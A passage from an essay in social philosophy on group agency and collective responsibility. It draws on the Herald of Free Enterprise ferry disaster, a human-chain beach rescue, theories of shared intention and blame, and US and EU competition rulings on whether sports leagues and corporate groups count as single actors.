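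French thinks that when people act within this structure, we can describe what they do in two ways. A manager signs a form to please his boss, and the company thereby buys a ship to open a new route. Both descriptions are true because the structure makes the manager's signing count as the company's purchase. The company's reason for buying the ship need not be the manager's reason for signing.

At Townsend Thoresen, the organization chart ran from the board through managers on shore to the captains and their crews. The captains asked for door lights, and managers whose job included deciding on such requests refused. On French's account, the refusal and the order to treat silence as readiness were both the company's decisions, even if no director ever heard about the refusal. Stanley's nap was not the company's act, because nothing in his position or the company's policy authorized it. French's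 account improves on the directing-mind rule, which could not attribute to the company anything decided below the top.

It works less well for the board's main failing. The directors never considered whether to issue safer orders, and a rule for recognizing decisions can't pick out one that nobody made. French later added a principle of "responsive adjustment" that helps here. If a company learns that something it did not intend has caused harm, or easily could, and then carries on as before, the earlier event is no longer a mere accident but part of how the company acts. The open-door sailing in 1983 may have begun as one crewman's lapse, but it became the company's failing when managers who knew about such sailings left the procedure unchanged.

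### Following a promise through a company

French's structure determines which decisions belong to a company. Pettit is more interested in what a company can do with its decisions when it deals with other people. Of the five elements in Pettit's account of group agency, the tidying robot already has the first, purposive flexibility. The other four need people, because the group's members must go along with the arrangement, authorize a voice to speak for the group, construct what that voice says, and thereby enable the group to commit itself. A group with all five is conversable, meaning that others can ask it things, rely on its answers and complain when it lets them down.

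Suppose a ferry company promises its passengers that no ship will leave port until an officer has seen the bow doors close. The promise has to come from someone with the authority to make it. The managing director can commit the company by announcing it at a press conference, but a steward who tells a passenger the same thing cannot, even if he is sincere.

Suppose that the company's timetable also promises that ships will leave within minutes of loading the last car, and that the new check takes longer than that. Different departments made the two promises, and neither has reason to notice the conflict, much as different majorities can create a discursive dilemma. The company has no consistent position until someone decides which promise takes priority. If the board puts the check ahead of the timetable, passengers can rely on that decision.

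The members then have to act on it. Captains wait for the officer's report, the purchasing department pays for cameras, and whoever draws up the crew schedules makes sure that an officer is free. Some of them may think the check is a waste of time, but Pettit requires only that they go along with it. If the captains keep sailing as they always have, the managing director has announced the check but the company is not carrying it out.

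The test is most demanding when the promise fails. People who merely report their intentions can later say that they misjudged what they wanted or changed their minds. On Pettit's account, someone who promises gives up both excuses. So if a ship sails with its doors open, the company can't say that the managing director had misread the board, or that the board had since changed its mind. It can still offer other excuses, for instance that a fault had frozen the camera picture, so the doors appeared closed. If it has no good excuse, it owes an apology, which again has to come from someone authorized to give it and which commits the members to doing better.

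Townsend Thoresen passes this test, though unevenly. It sold tickets, kept to a timetable and answered its captains' letters. But the captains' warnings about the doors stopped with managers who did not take them seriously. The company behaved badly, but it was able to respond, as it showed by fitting the lights within days of the disaster. What the members do after a disaster is better evidence of conversability than an apology alone, because any public relations firm can write a moving apology for a company that intends to change nothing.

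### Three conditions for blaming a company

A company that can make and break promises may also be fit for blame. Pettit takes this to mean more than having caused harm or having to pay for it, since parents may have to pay for what their teenager breaks even if they did nothing wrong. His three conditions for being fit for blame are much like List's. The group must be an autonomous agent facing a choice between better and worse options, have the understanding and evidence to judge them, and have enough control to act on its judgment.

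Townsend Thoresen clearly faced a choice of the right kind when its captains asked for the lights. It also met Pettit's second condition, which requires access to evidence, because the evidence was in the company's own correspondence. The directors never thought about the question, but this does not excuse the company, because it could have put the question on its agenda.

The third condition is the hardest to defend, because anything a company does is done by some person, who controls it. If Sabel, Lewry and the managers on shore controlled everything that happened, the company seems to have been left with nothing to control. Pettit answers with an analogy to water boiling in a sealed flask. As the water boils, it becomes almost certain that some molecule will strike the glass hard enough to crack it, and eventually one does. The temperature consists in the motion of the molecules, so it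 adds no force of its own, yet both the temperature and the molecule help to explain the break. Similarly, a company can arrange for somebody to carry out a task, with others ready to step in, while the person who does it controls whether he is the one to do it.

The earlier sailings fit this picture fairly well. The crews and ships varied, but the orders and the missing lights stayed the same, so it was likely that some ferry would eventually leave with its doors open. Stanley's nap is why that ferry was the *Herald*. Still, five known cases among many thousands of departures are far from the near certainty of the boiling flask. The company also did not arrange for ships to sail with open doors in the way it arranged for them to sail on time. It controlled whether anyone would notice the open doors, which better supports a charge of negligence than one of deliberate harm.

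Pettit uses the *Herald* to show why blaming individuals may not be enough. The people who carry out a group's decisions often have partial excuses. A director may not have seen the captains' letters. An officer may be under pressure to leave early, or may reasonably believe that a colleague is at the doors. Once we allow for these excuses, the blame that remains may add up to much less than the harm seems to call for. Pettit would still hold individuals responsible for what they could have refused to do, and the company responsible for organizing things so that harm was likely. If we blamed only individuals, he warns, people could set up organizations in which nobody is ever fully to blame.

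The *Herald* is an imperfect example of such a gap. Sheen named three people and criticized the directors severely, so there were individuals to blame, but the trial lacked proof to a criminal standard. Pettit's invented case of the three-worker company shows the problem more clearly. The company gives up its pay rise to buy a safety guard, and the spouses of the poorer workers want to complain that the sacrifice is unfair. Each worker can truthfully reply that he was against it and could not have foreseen what the vote on the separate questions would produce. If the spouses have a complaint against anyone, it is against the company.

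Pettit also has a more practical argument for blaming groups, which applies even if they are not yet fit for blame. Parents sometimes tell a teenager that they will hold him responsible for any damage at his party, knowing he may not yet be ready for that responsibility, because treating him as responsible helps him become so. Blaming a whole company may likewise prompt its shareholders to install checks on the board. This is a reason to hold badly organized groups responsible, but it makes blame weaker evidence that a group was already an agent.

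### Reform of the directing-mind rule

*Two Other Stories*, a chapter on the case, describes how the failed prosecution contributed to a change in the law. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which came into force in April 2008, an organization can now be convicted even if no individual director or manager is guilty. It commits the offense if the way it manages or organizes its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Failings by senior management must be a substantial element of the breach. The jury may also consider whether the organization's attitudes, policies or accepted practices encouraged the failure, which comes close to asking whether it had a disease of sloppiness.

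The Act also departs from a purely formal criterion in the organizations it covers. Besides companies, these include police forces, many government departments, and partnerships and trade unions that employ people. An ordinary partnership is not a separate legal person under English law, but for this offense the Act treats it as if it owed duties of its own.

Under the new Act, prosecutors would not have needed to find one guilty director at Townsend Thoresen, and Sheen's findings about the board would have counted directly against the company. But a conviction would still not have been easy. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the company's conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect, and the company could have pointed out that other operators also ran ferries without door lights.

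Convictions have been rare. The first was in 2011, when Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings was convicted over the death of a young geologist in a trench collapse. By 2017 prosecutors had won about 25 convictions, fewer than three a year, although the government had expected 10 to 13 additional cases a year. Most of the convicted companies were small or medium-sized. Cotswold had only a handful of employees and one director in charge, so it might have been convicted under the old rule too. When prosecutors charged a much larger organisation, an NHS hospital trust in Kent, the judge stopped the trial in 2016 for lack of evidence.

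A prosecution can also fail on causation. Four workers died in an explosion at a wood mill in Cheshire, and prosecutors charged its operator, Wood Treatment Limited. According to Pinsent Masons' *Acquittals highlight high bar to UK corporate manslaughter prosecution*, the Court of Appeal upheld the acquittal because there was a realistic possibility that the explosion had an innocent cause. A theory of group agency could not have resolved that doubt about the cause.

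Parliament took a different approach to financial crime. Since December 2023, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, an organization is guilty of fraud, bribery and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within the scope of their authority. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included a clause extending this rule to all crimes. The rule covers less senior people than the directing-mind rule did, so a head of operations might count as well as a director. But it still requires one guilty person, and in that respect it is further from French and Pettit than the 2007 Act is. The 2023 Act also made it an offense for a large organization to fail to prevent fraud committed for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures in place, so liability for that offense depends partly on how the organization works.

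### The view that only people act

Some philosophers think this whole line of reform rests on a figure of speech. In an early version of this objection, Thomas Aquinas argued that when a group does something, either some of its members do it and the fault is theirs, or all of them do it and divide the fault among themselves, so no fault is left for the group itself.

Manuel Velasquez gave the argument its best-known modern form. In a thesis on corporate moral agency, Jacobsen summarizes Velasquez's view as holding that a corporation is only a metaphorical way of referring to a group of people. Velasquez holds that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if the agent both formed the intention and carried it out with a body under its direct control. A person can be responsible for raising an arm because the intention and the arm are both theirs. On this view, a company acts only through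 the bodies of its employees, who have their own intentions, so the employees are responsible and the company is not.

Pettit replies that control need not be this direct, as the flask example was meant to show. The requirement seems too strict even for human beings, since a general who orders the shelling of a town is responsible for it without touching a gun. Velasquez could answer that the general at least gave the order himself, whereas a company can give an order only through someone else. The dispute is therefore over whether a procedure that leads people to speak and act can itself be a source of decisions, or whether only the people in it can.

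Kirk Ludwig gives a subtler version of the objection in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017). He accepts that companies make promises and explains how they do so without any agents except people. When a lawyer signs a contract for a client, the signature counts as the client's because everyone concerned accepts a rule that gives it that effect. Ludwig calls this proxy agency, and he thinks spokespersons work in the same way. On this view, the managing director's announcement about the bow doors counts as the company's promise because individual members and outsiders share a rule about who may speak for the company.

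This is a good account of the first step in the conversability test, and Pettit could accept most of it, but it has more trouble with the later steps. A lawyer is meant to express the client's own views, but if there is no group agent, it is unclear whose views the managing director expresses. They can't always be the members' views, since in the three-worker company every member rejects what the company decides. Ludwig can say that the members accepted the procedure and therefore its results. But then we need the procedure, rather than the members' opinions about the result, to explain what the company promises and whether it will keep its word. The two sides then agree about nearly everything that happens in the company and disagree mainly about whether to call it an agent.

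A skeptic can also grant that the organization was at fault and deny that this shows agency. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting a system. We can predict a chess computer by supposing that it wants to win, and a keyboard by assuming that it works as designed. If someone spills water on the keyboard, we have to look at its physical parts. Moen argues that we often have to explain groups in this last way, with the members as the parts. The *Herald* case seems to call for an explanation based on design. Sheen found that the system for checking doors was badly designed, and a badly designed bridge can kill people without being an agent.

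Unlike a bridge, the company could be given reasons to change. Its captains wrote to it with such reasons, and it had people whose job was to consider them and a way of acting on what those people decided. The company's fault lay partly in how it dealt with the captains' requests, and a description of its design alone leaves that out. Moen does not deny that we may be right to hold some groups responsible. He disputes the claim that treating them as agents helps us predict what they will do.

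### Pauer-Studer on the norms that make a company

In *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, Herlinde Pauer-Studer says that List and Pettit require too little for agency. She objects that a functional test treats a group's decision procedure as a mechanical device and judges it by whether it runs smoothly. She doesn't think even the tidying robot is really an agent. A hungry person who walks to a café does more than convert a desire into movement, because she can ask whether hunger is a good enough reason to go. List and Pettit bring in reasoning and obligations later in their book, but Pauer-Studer objects that they add these to the functional model without explaining the connection.

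She also thinks the functional account gets the order of explanation wrong. A group uses a voting procedure as a means to its ends, so the group and its ends must exist before anyone can say which procedure suits it. Its constitution, in a broad sense that includes its legal form, structure and aims, makes it the group it is. A university and a cartel, for example, need different procedures because they are different kinds of group.

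Pauer-Studer connects these norms with action by borrowing the philosopher David Velleman's idea that agents try to act in ways that make sense to themselves. A company that claims to care about workers' welfare but moves production to a country where it can exploit them acts in a way that doesn't make sense by its own standards. So does a ferry line that promises safe passage but refuses to fit a warning light. Townsend Thoresen's conduct would make sense only if its real priority was leaving on time.

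This explains why outsiders can criticize a company by its own standards, which is less prominent in the functional test. But a functionalist can accept the explanation. If a company's managers check decisions against its safety policy and reverse the ones that conflict with it, the policy affects how the company works, and a functional test should detect that. If the policy affects nothing, it is hard to see how it could be part of what makes the company an agent. Pauer-Studer would probably answer that describing how a norm affects behavior is not the same as saying what anyone ought to do. That is true, but a test of agency has to establish only whether a group can respond to reasons, not whether those reasons are good.

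Making sense can't be a strict requirement for agency either. Pauer-Studer rejects Christine Korsgaard's attempt to build morality into agency because people who act badly are still agents. The same goes for companies that act incoherently. Townsend Thoresen was still an agent when it neglected its passengers' safety. Otherwise, only individuals could have been blamed for the neglect.

Her point about order is more troublesome because it suggests a circle: a group has to adopt a procedure to become an agent, but adopting a procedure seems to require an agent. Leo Townsend raises the same worry against Pettit in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013). He compares a panel of judges with a sample of television viewers who want the Olympic diving to replace one of two shows, though for each show, a majority opposes dropping it. The inconsistency in the viewers' combined answers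 isn't a problem for them, because they have no joint task, but it would become one if they bought the television station. Even then, Townsend doubts that they could respond as a group before they were one, and he tentatively suggests that a group's standing depends partly on whether others recognize it.

For companies, at least, the circularity is easy to avoid. Founders are already agents, and they can agree as individuals on who will decide what before the company exists. Some of what a company does next depends on recognition by others. It can make a promise to passengers, for example, only if they take the managing director's word as the company's. But the refusal to fit the door lights was the company's decision even if no one outside knew about it.

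## Strangers who rescue a swimmer without forming an agent

Pettit uses a rescue on a beach to argue that acting together does not make a group an agent. Strangers can save a swimmer together without the founders, officers and rules that companies have.

A child gets into trouble while swimming, and everyone on the beach can see it. Each of them wants to save her, but nobody is able or willing to go in alone. An obvious plan is to form a human chain into the water, and it is clear that if anyone starts one, enough others will join. They link arms, the person at the far end reaches the child, and they bring her ashore.

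Strangers who form a human chain to rescue a swimmer act jointly, and most philosophers explain joint action by a shared intention. They disagree about what sharing an intention involves, and therefore about what follows if a man in the middle of the chain lets go and walks away.

### What the rescuers share

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes two scenes in a park that John Searle compares. In one, it starts to rain and people run separately to the same shelter. In the other, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Searle thinks the difference lies in what the runners intend. Each dancer intends to run as part of something "we" are doing, and he holds that this we-intention cannot be reduced to ordinary intentions plus beliefs about other people. He imagines business school graduates who have all read Adam Smith and who each intend to do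 their part in helping humanity by pursuing their own interests. Their intentions match and they may know it, but they are not cooperating.

On Searle's account, each rescuer has a we-intention, such as "we are saving the child". Each rescuer's we-intention is in their own head, and they could have it even if the others were a hallucination. If one rescuer walks away, he has dropped his we-intention and the others may keep theirs. Nothing in the account gives them a special complaint against him. Searle also does not explain how different people's we-intentions must fit together, which matters if two rescuers start human chains from opposite ends of the beach.

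Michael Bratman explains shared intentions in terms of individual ones. On his account, each rescuer intends that they save the child together, and intends to act in line with the others' intentions and because of them. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge among them. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, they don't yet share an intention to paint it. The rescuers can have different motives, though, so one may act out of love for the child and another in the hope of being in the newspaper.

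David Velleman objected to this view on the grounds that people can intend only what they take to be up to them. No single rescuer can settle whether a chain forms. Bratman replies that a person can intend something that depends on others if the others' behavior is predictable enough, just as one can intend to sunbathe if the forecast is good. Pettit's beach meets this condition, because everyone can see that others will join. In a more hesitant crowd, the first person into the water might hope for a chain without intending one.

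If the man walks away, the others must adjust their plans or give up. Bratman thinks the man may also have broken a moral duty to live up to expectations he deliberately created, such as those of the woman who went in up to her neck because he was holding her arm. But Bratman does not think such duties are essential to joint action. For example, two raiders can plunder a village together without either having a duty to the other to loot it thoroughly.

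Margaret Gilbert (1990), in *Walking Together*, argues that obligations are built into joint action. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack strides ahead, Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert explains this by saying that the two are jointly committed, which makes them the "plural subject" of a goal. She argues that matching personal goals cannot explain it. People become jointly committed by openly expressing their readiness to be, and afterwards no one can cancel the commitment alone. On the beach, taking a neighbor's arm would express readiness. The man who leaves without the others' agreement therefore violates a commitment to them, and they can rebuke him in a way that someone watching from the road cannot. Gilbert says these obligations are not moral ones, so they bind the raiders too, and even people coerced into joining.

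Many philosophers find the ban on leaving without the others' consent too strict. A rescuer who feels sudden chest pain should not need that consent before he lets go. It seems enough that he owes the others a warning, which preserves Gilbert's point that they have a special standing to complain.

Gilbert's account also allows a joint intention to outlast everyone's wish to carry it out. If all the rescuers have privately given up but nobody admits it, she would say that they still jointly intend to save the child. Luke Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, replies that mainly the binding force of the commitment survives. That seems right, because if a wave broke the chain, rescuers who had all given up would probably not form it again.

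Raimo Tuomela distinguishes two ways of cooperating. In the I-mode, people pursue their own goals, which may require others' help. In the we-mode, they act as members of a group. His *Response to Kirk Ludwig's paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning* gives three criteria for the we-mode: a group reason, collectivity and collective commitment. Roughly, the members act for the group's reasons, succeed or fail together, and are committed to the goal as a group. An I-mode rescuer asks what she should do given what the others are doing, while a we-mode rescuer asks what the group should do and then works out her part.

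Strangers with only seconds to act could be in either the I-mode or the we-mode. If they are in the I-mode, the man who leaves has abandoned a means to his own goal, though he may still deserve moral blame. If they are in the we-mode, he has also let down a group to which he was committed. Ludwig argues that ordinary individual intentions could satisfy all three of Tuomela's criteria, which Tuomela denies. But Tuomela himself treats group agents as social constructions, and in places as fictions, so even a we-mode rescue would not create an agent in addition to the individual people on the beach.

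### Why the chain is not an agent

Pettit asks what the rescuers would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff edge. The group's organization doesn't settle this, because it covers only the chain. We could only guess, by asking what plan such helpful people would be likely to think of. Like the strikers whose employer offers them shares, the rescuers have no plan for making plans. Pettit allows that we can ascribe beliefs and intentions to them as a group on this one occasion, but there is no fact about how the group would revise those attitudes if the situation changed.

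Pettit counts a tidying robot as an agent even though it has a single task and would be useless on a cliff, so one might object that the robot is no more versatile than the chain. The chain also adapts, since the rescuers shift along the beach if the current carries the child sideways. But the robot has a built-in way of adjusting its movements, while the chain moves only if the rescuers happen to agree on where to go. If half of them pull left and half pull right, the group has no way of choosing a direction. This difference is real but seems to be one of degree, and a chain whose members respond quickly to one another's shouts is more like the robot than Pettit's description suggests. Roelofs allows for such cases by calling some groups "quasi-agential", meaning that they resemble agents in certain respects without fully being agents.

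Skeptics about group agency go further and say that every group is like the chain. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, bases this view on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research. Tomasello argues that chimpanzees hunting monkeys coordinate their positions, but each is trying to catch the monkey for itself, whereas humans can adopt a common goal and take different roles in pursuing it. Spiegel thinks that even a state at war is just many individuals who have synchronized their behavior in this way. This account fits the beach rescue, which can be fully explained by what each rescuer saw, wanted and did. It has more trouble explaining how a company can follow a decision that all its members opposed.

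The rescuers' plan deserves respect even if the group is not an agent. An AI system that broke up their chain would interfere with each person in it and endanger the child.

### From a chain to a rescue club

Now suppose the rescuers start meeting every week to practice forming a chain, then elect a captain, adopt rules and buy a boat. The accounts differ on which of these changes matters most.

| Account | Change that matters most | Why |
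|---|---|---|
| Searle | None | The rescuers already had we-intentions on the beach |
| Bratman | Weekly meetings | Their plans now have to fit together over months |
| Gilbert | Rules | Joint commitment to a rule can bind members to later decisions they dislike |
| Tuomela | Weekly meetings | The group gains a lasting purpose that members can act for |
| Pettit | A captain or rules | The group can decide what to do in new situations |

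Pettit thinks weekly meetings alone do little to make the group an agent. The members get better at forming a chain, but if that is all they have agreed on, nothing yet settles what they would do with a life raft.

A group with a captain can respond to situations that nobody discussed in advance, provided the members go along with the captain's decisions, such as using the raft. However, a captain who dictates everything is like Hobbes's king, and Pettit accepts that the captain may then be the only agent. Electing the captain weakens this objection, because the members can choose a successor and the club can keep its policies when the captain leaves.

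Rules weaken it further. If a committee decides by Pettit's method of straw votes and reconsideration, and the captain only announces the outcome, the club may end up with a policy that neither the captain nor a majority of the members would have chosen. Pettit's case for calling the club an agent in its own right is strongest here.

The boat adds the least, because four friends can own one and still have to agree afresh about every trip. Ownership matters indirectly, though, because it raises connected questions: whether to repair the boat, whether to raise the membership fee and whether to spend less on training. A club that votes on these separately may run into the discursive dilemma, so buying a boat can push a group toward the kind of procedure that Pettit requires.

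The club might also hire a boatman who works only for his wages. Pettit would count him as a member if he knowingly plays his part in what the club does, even if he does it unwillingly and because he can't find another job. Knowing participation separates human groups from ant colonies and beehives, whose members contribute more or less automatically. Pettit doubts that people could form a group agent that way, because we regard what we do for a group as our own action, for which others can hold us responsible.

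The boatman need not share the club's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, a physics graduate student whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student contributes to that effort but cares only about a career and a mortgage. A group agent can therefore act through people who do not share its intention, and people can act jointly on a shared intention without forming a group agent, as those in the chain do.

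### When spokespersons disagree

Suppose a club's captain promises the organizers of a swimming race that the club's boat will be there, while the club's treasurer tells them that it won't. Pettit concedes that his account has a gap where a group's spokespersons conflict.

The gap is awkward because Pettit thinks that an authorized announcement, if the members go along with it, creates the club's intention rather than reporting one it already had. So the organizers cannot resolve the conflict by finding out what the club intended all along.

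The club's rules will often resolve the conflict. If only the captain can commit the boat, the treasurer spoke without authority and the promise stands. If the rules give them equal authority, the club has no settled intention about the race until the committee decides. That is no worse than a person being undecided, provided the club has a way to decide. The case is harder if the captain and treasurer each have followers who obey no one else. Pettit says that a group whose members refuse to revise inconsistent votes fails as a group and may have to dissolve, and the same seems true here. There might be two clubs in a coalition, or none. The gap is therefore less damaging to the account than it first seems, but an outsider may be unable to tell a temporary dispute from a permanent split until one side gives way.

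### Bond markets and blocked ambulances

Some collectives have no spokesperson, yet people talk as if they had aims. People say the bond market punishes governments that borrow too much, because investors demand higher interest from them. Traffic that blocks an ambulance can look as if it were trying to delay it.

Pettit argues against treating such groups as agents. If the members' separate aims explain the pattern in their behavior, the pattern is not robust, because it could disappear when those aims change. Otherwise, we need evidence of a shared commitment that explains it.

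In an ordinary traffic jam, every driver wants to get home and the road is full. If the drivers hear a siren and have room to pull over, most of them will, and the jam will no longer seem aimed at blocking the ambulance. But suppose that whenever the ambulance changes lanes, cars move across to stop it. The drivers' wish to get home does not explain that, so we would look for another explanation, perhaps a protest they had planned together. Such a protest would be joint action, but it would take more to show that the protesters were an agent.

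The argument is less convincing about the bond market, where separate aims produce a fairly robust pattern. Investors come and go, and some are saving for pensions while others want a quick profit, but the pattern persists because nearly everyone who lends money wants it back. A better reason to deny that the market is an agent is that it cannot take up a new proposal. If a finance minister offered to raise taxes next year in return for lower interest rates now, prices would move as investors guessed what the offer was worth, but nobody could accept or refuse it for the market.

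Requiring a shared commitment also assumes that agency depends on how members are related. Someone who uses a purely behavioral test could reject that assumption, and some such tests may count markets as agents. Pettit's stronger argument is that people form group agents only by knowingly going along with them. An investor can buy a bond without going along with any collective decision.

### Blaming a crowd that does nothing

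Suppose instead that everyone stays on the sand and the child drowns. If the people on the beach do not form an agent, it seems we could blame them only as individuals.

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held argued that we can sometimes blame an unorganized crowd. Her best-known example is a few strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. If any reasonable person could see what the strangers ought to do together, Held thinks they can be blamed for not doing it. If the right action is unclear, they may still be to blame for not forming a group that could decide. At the beach, the right action is clear because the chain is an obvious plan. Held also thinks people must be aware of the moral nature of an act to be blamed for it, so someone who rings a doorbell without knowing that it is wired to a bomb is not to blame for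 the explosion.

Held adds that if a random collection is to blame, so is every member, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, raises two objections, using a version of the subway case in which the attacker is too strong for any one passenger. First, it is unclear what each passenger is to blame for. None of them is morally required to step in alone and risk serious injury. Each can be to blame for not trying to organize the others, but that is a personal failure rather than the group's failure to act. Second, one passenger may call the police and beg the others for help while they avoid her eyes. The group that failed to act still includes her, but she has done nothing wrong.

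Schmid concludes that the passengers can be collectively to blame without each being personally to blame. Collective blame requires them to be jointly aware of the failure as "ours", and one condition for this is joint attention. If two passengers both see the attack, each knows that the other sees it, and one refuses to help, the failure belongs to both but only the one who refused is personally to blame.

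The second objection refutes Held's claim about every member, but it is less clear that we need Schmid's alternative. Once we have blamed each person who could have helped start a chain and did not, it is hard to say what blame remains for the crowd. Looking at individuals also lets us distinguish their excuses. Roelofs describes three reasons why people who want the same thing may fail to act together: they don't know that the others want it too, they can't settle on a plan, or each would rather leave the effort to someone else. A sunbather who thinks nobody else has noticed the child has a better excuse than one who is waiting for others to make the rescue.

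Sara Rachel Chant offers a case in which this approach seems to leave nobody to blame. Three gunmen are pointing guns at one another, and none can safely lower his weapon. A child nearby is dying of thirst, and they could save the child if each gave up the last sip of water in his flask. Chant argues that none of them is individually responsible for the death but that the three are responsible collectively, although they are not a collective agent. Schmid answers that the failure to help is the collection's own because the three choose to threaten one another instead of helping. But that choice also gives us a reason to blame each gunman for his part in creating the standoff. If they had got into it innocently, it might be that no one is to blame for the child's death.

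### A logic of helping

Blame and credit depend on who brought something about, which is hard to say when no one did it alone. In *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, Troquard (2025) gives a formal answer based on how the members of a group help one another, without requiring a shared intention.

The logic has two basic expressions. E<sub>i</sub>φ means that person *i* brings about φ, and A<sub>i</sub>φ means that *i* tries to. Let φ be "the child is ashore". Then *i* successfully assists *j* in getting her ashore, written [*i*:*j*]φ, if

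E<sub>i</sub>(A<sub>j</sub>φ → φ) ∧ A<sub>j</sub>φ.

In words, *i* brings it about that the child gets ashore if *j* tries to get her there, and *j* does try. This can be true even if neither brings about the rescue alone.

Troquard represents the ties within a group as a network of links, each running from one or more helpers to the one or more people they assist. For three people lifting a piano, he draws one link from each person to the other two, and the same network fits a chain of three rescuers. The group brings about φ if, in at least one permitted network, every link is a case of successful assistance. The network must include every member of the group and no outsiders. The whole group cannot be at either end of a link, so Troquard explains what the group does entirely through its smaller parts.

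Troquard's logic gives sensible answers about credit because it includes an extra person only if that person has a place in a suitable network of help. In some earlier logics, if a group brings something about, so does every larger group that contains it, which would give the sunbathers a share in the rescue. In others, no larger group does. On Troquard's account, if one of the three rescuers walks away before the child is safe, the links from him fail and the trio no longer brings about the rescue through that network. The other two may still bring it about as a pair if they can manage without him.

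By Pettit's standard, this is a logic of joint action, despite its name. It describes who achieved what on one occasion, but not what the rescuers would do if they had a life raft. Its conditions for joint action are also weaker than Bratman's or Gilbert's. Under this logic, a swimmer and a person holding her rope from behind a rock could bring about a rescue together without either knowing who the other was.

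The logic excludes the ordinary traffic jam because the drivers are not trying to stop the ambulance, so none of them can be assisting another in stopping it. What else it excludes depends on which networks its user chooses to count. On the most permissive choice, a single link is enough for a pair, so if one person holds a football steady while another kicks it, the two form a group that scores the goal. A stricter user could require help in both directions.

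## A league of rival firms (American Needle v. NFL)

Unlike the strangers on the beach, the 32 teams of the National Football League (NFL), the main professional league in American football, have settled, elaborate ways of making decisions together. But they are also business rivals, whereas the strangers all wanted the same thing. *American Needle v. NFL* (2010) arose from a dispute about hats, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the teams were one actor or many.

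Until 1963, each team managed its own logos and other trademarks. That year the teams formed a company, NFL Properties, to license them (Lindsay, 2019, *American Needle Ten Years Later*). At first, the company let several manufacturers make hats with team logos. One was American Needle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NFL, Member Teams Not a “Single Entity” Immune to Prosecution*. In 2000 the teams authorized NFL Properties to grant an exclusive license, and it chose Reebok. American Needle lost its license and sued Reebok, the league, the licensing company and the teams.

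### Why the number of actors mattered

American competition law restricts firms that act together more than a firm that acts alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, which require at least two parties. Section 2 also covers firms acting alone, but only if they monopolize a market or try to. A bakery can probably double its prices legally, but two rival bakeries that agree to double theirs have broken Section 1. If the league and its teams were a single actor, choosing Reebok would be like any company's choice of a business partner, and American Needle would have no case under Section 1.

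The NFL (2009) made this argument in its brief to the Supreme Court, and two lower courts had already accepted it. The appeals court reasoned that no team can produce a football game alone. It also rejected American Needle's claim that a single entity must have a complete unity of interest, because even an ordinary firm contains competing interests. List also accepts that a group agent can contain competing interests.

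The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled unanimously against the league. Justice Stevens, who wrote the opinion, asked whether the teams' agreement joined together "independent centers of decisionmaking". Constantine Cannon's *American Needle Scores Touchdown Against NFL In Supreme Court* quotes his finding that each team is an independently owned and managed business. The teams compete for fans, ticket sales, players and coaches. They are also potential rivals in licensing, because a hat company could seek a logo from either the New Orleans Saints or the Indianapolis Colts.

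Stevens accepted that the teams have to cooperate to produce and schedule games. But members of a price-fixing cartel also have a common interest in their agreement, and that does not make them one firm. In his view, a good reason for cooperating may make an agreement lawful, but it does not change how many parties there are. The ruling therefore left the legality of the exclusive license to the lower courts, which were to weigh its benefits for competition against its harms, and the parties later settled.

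### A parent and its subsidiary

The Court looked at how the parties operate rather than at their legal form, an approach it drew from *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), which had the opposite result. In 1972 Copperweld bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing that its previous owner had run as an internal division. Copperweld made Regal a separate corporation and kept all the shares. When a former Regal manager set up a competing business, Copperweld wrote to firms that might deal with him, warning that it would protect its rights. One of them canceled his order for a tubing mill, which delayed his business by nine months. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired, and the damages, tripled as the law required, came to about $7.5 million.

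The U.S. Supreme Court overturned this verdict because a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other. It compared them to a team of horses with a single driver. How closely Copperweld supervised Regal did not matter, since it could take full control at any moment. The Court also saw no meaningful difference between Regal's operations as a division and later as a corporation. If separate incorporation were enough to expose companies to conspiracy claims, they could reorganize their subsidiaries as divisions, as the liquor company Seagram did after losing a case in 1951.

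Seagram's response is a good argument against a formal criterion, because a company can change its legal form without changing who makes its decisions. Lindsay describes *American Needle* as the converse case. The NFL looked like one organization but had many decision-makers, unlike Copperweld and Regal, which looked like two companies but had only one.

The comparison with horses also suggests that these rulings are a limited guide to agency. A horse is an agent on List and Pettit's definition, and it remains one in harness. The jury had considered whether Regal had its own managers, clients, bank accounts and policies. A company with all of these could well be a group agent even if its owner can overrule it. The Court only had to decide whether Copperweld and Regal were separate economic actors whose agreement could reduce competition. Similarly, the independence of the NFL's teams shows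 that there were at least 32 agents, but it does not rule out the league as another, since the members of a group agent are usually agents themselves.

### One undertaking made of several companies

European Union competition law applies to "undertakings", and an undertaking can consist of several legal persons. In *American Needle* the league wanted to be treated as a single actor because that would have protected it from a conspiracy claim. Companies in Europe often want to be treated as separate, because one company in an undertaking may be liable for what another has done. In either system, then, a group's description of itself is weak evidence of whether it is a single actor.

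The leading judgment on parent companies is the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009). Companies in the Akzo Nobel group had belonged to a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin that farmers add to animal feed, but the group's parent company had not taken part. The European Commission, which enforces the competition rules, fined the parent jointly with four of its subsidiaries, for a total of €20.99 million. The Court upheld the fine because the parent and its subsidiaries formed a single economic unit, and that unit had broken the law.

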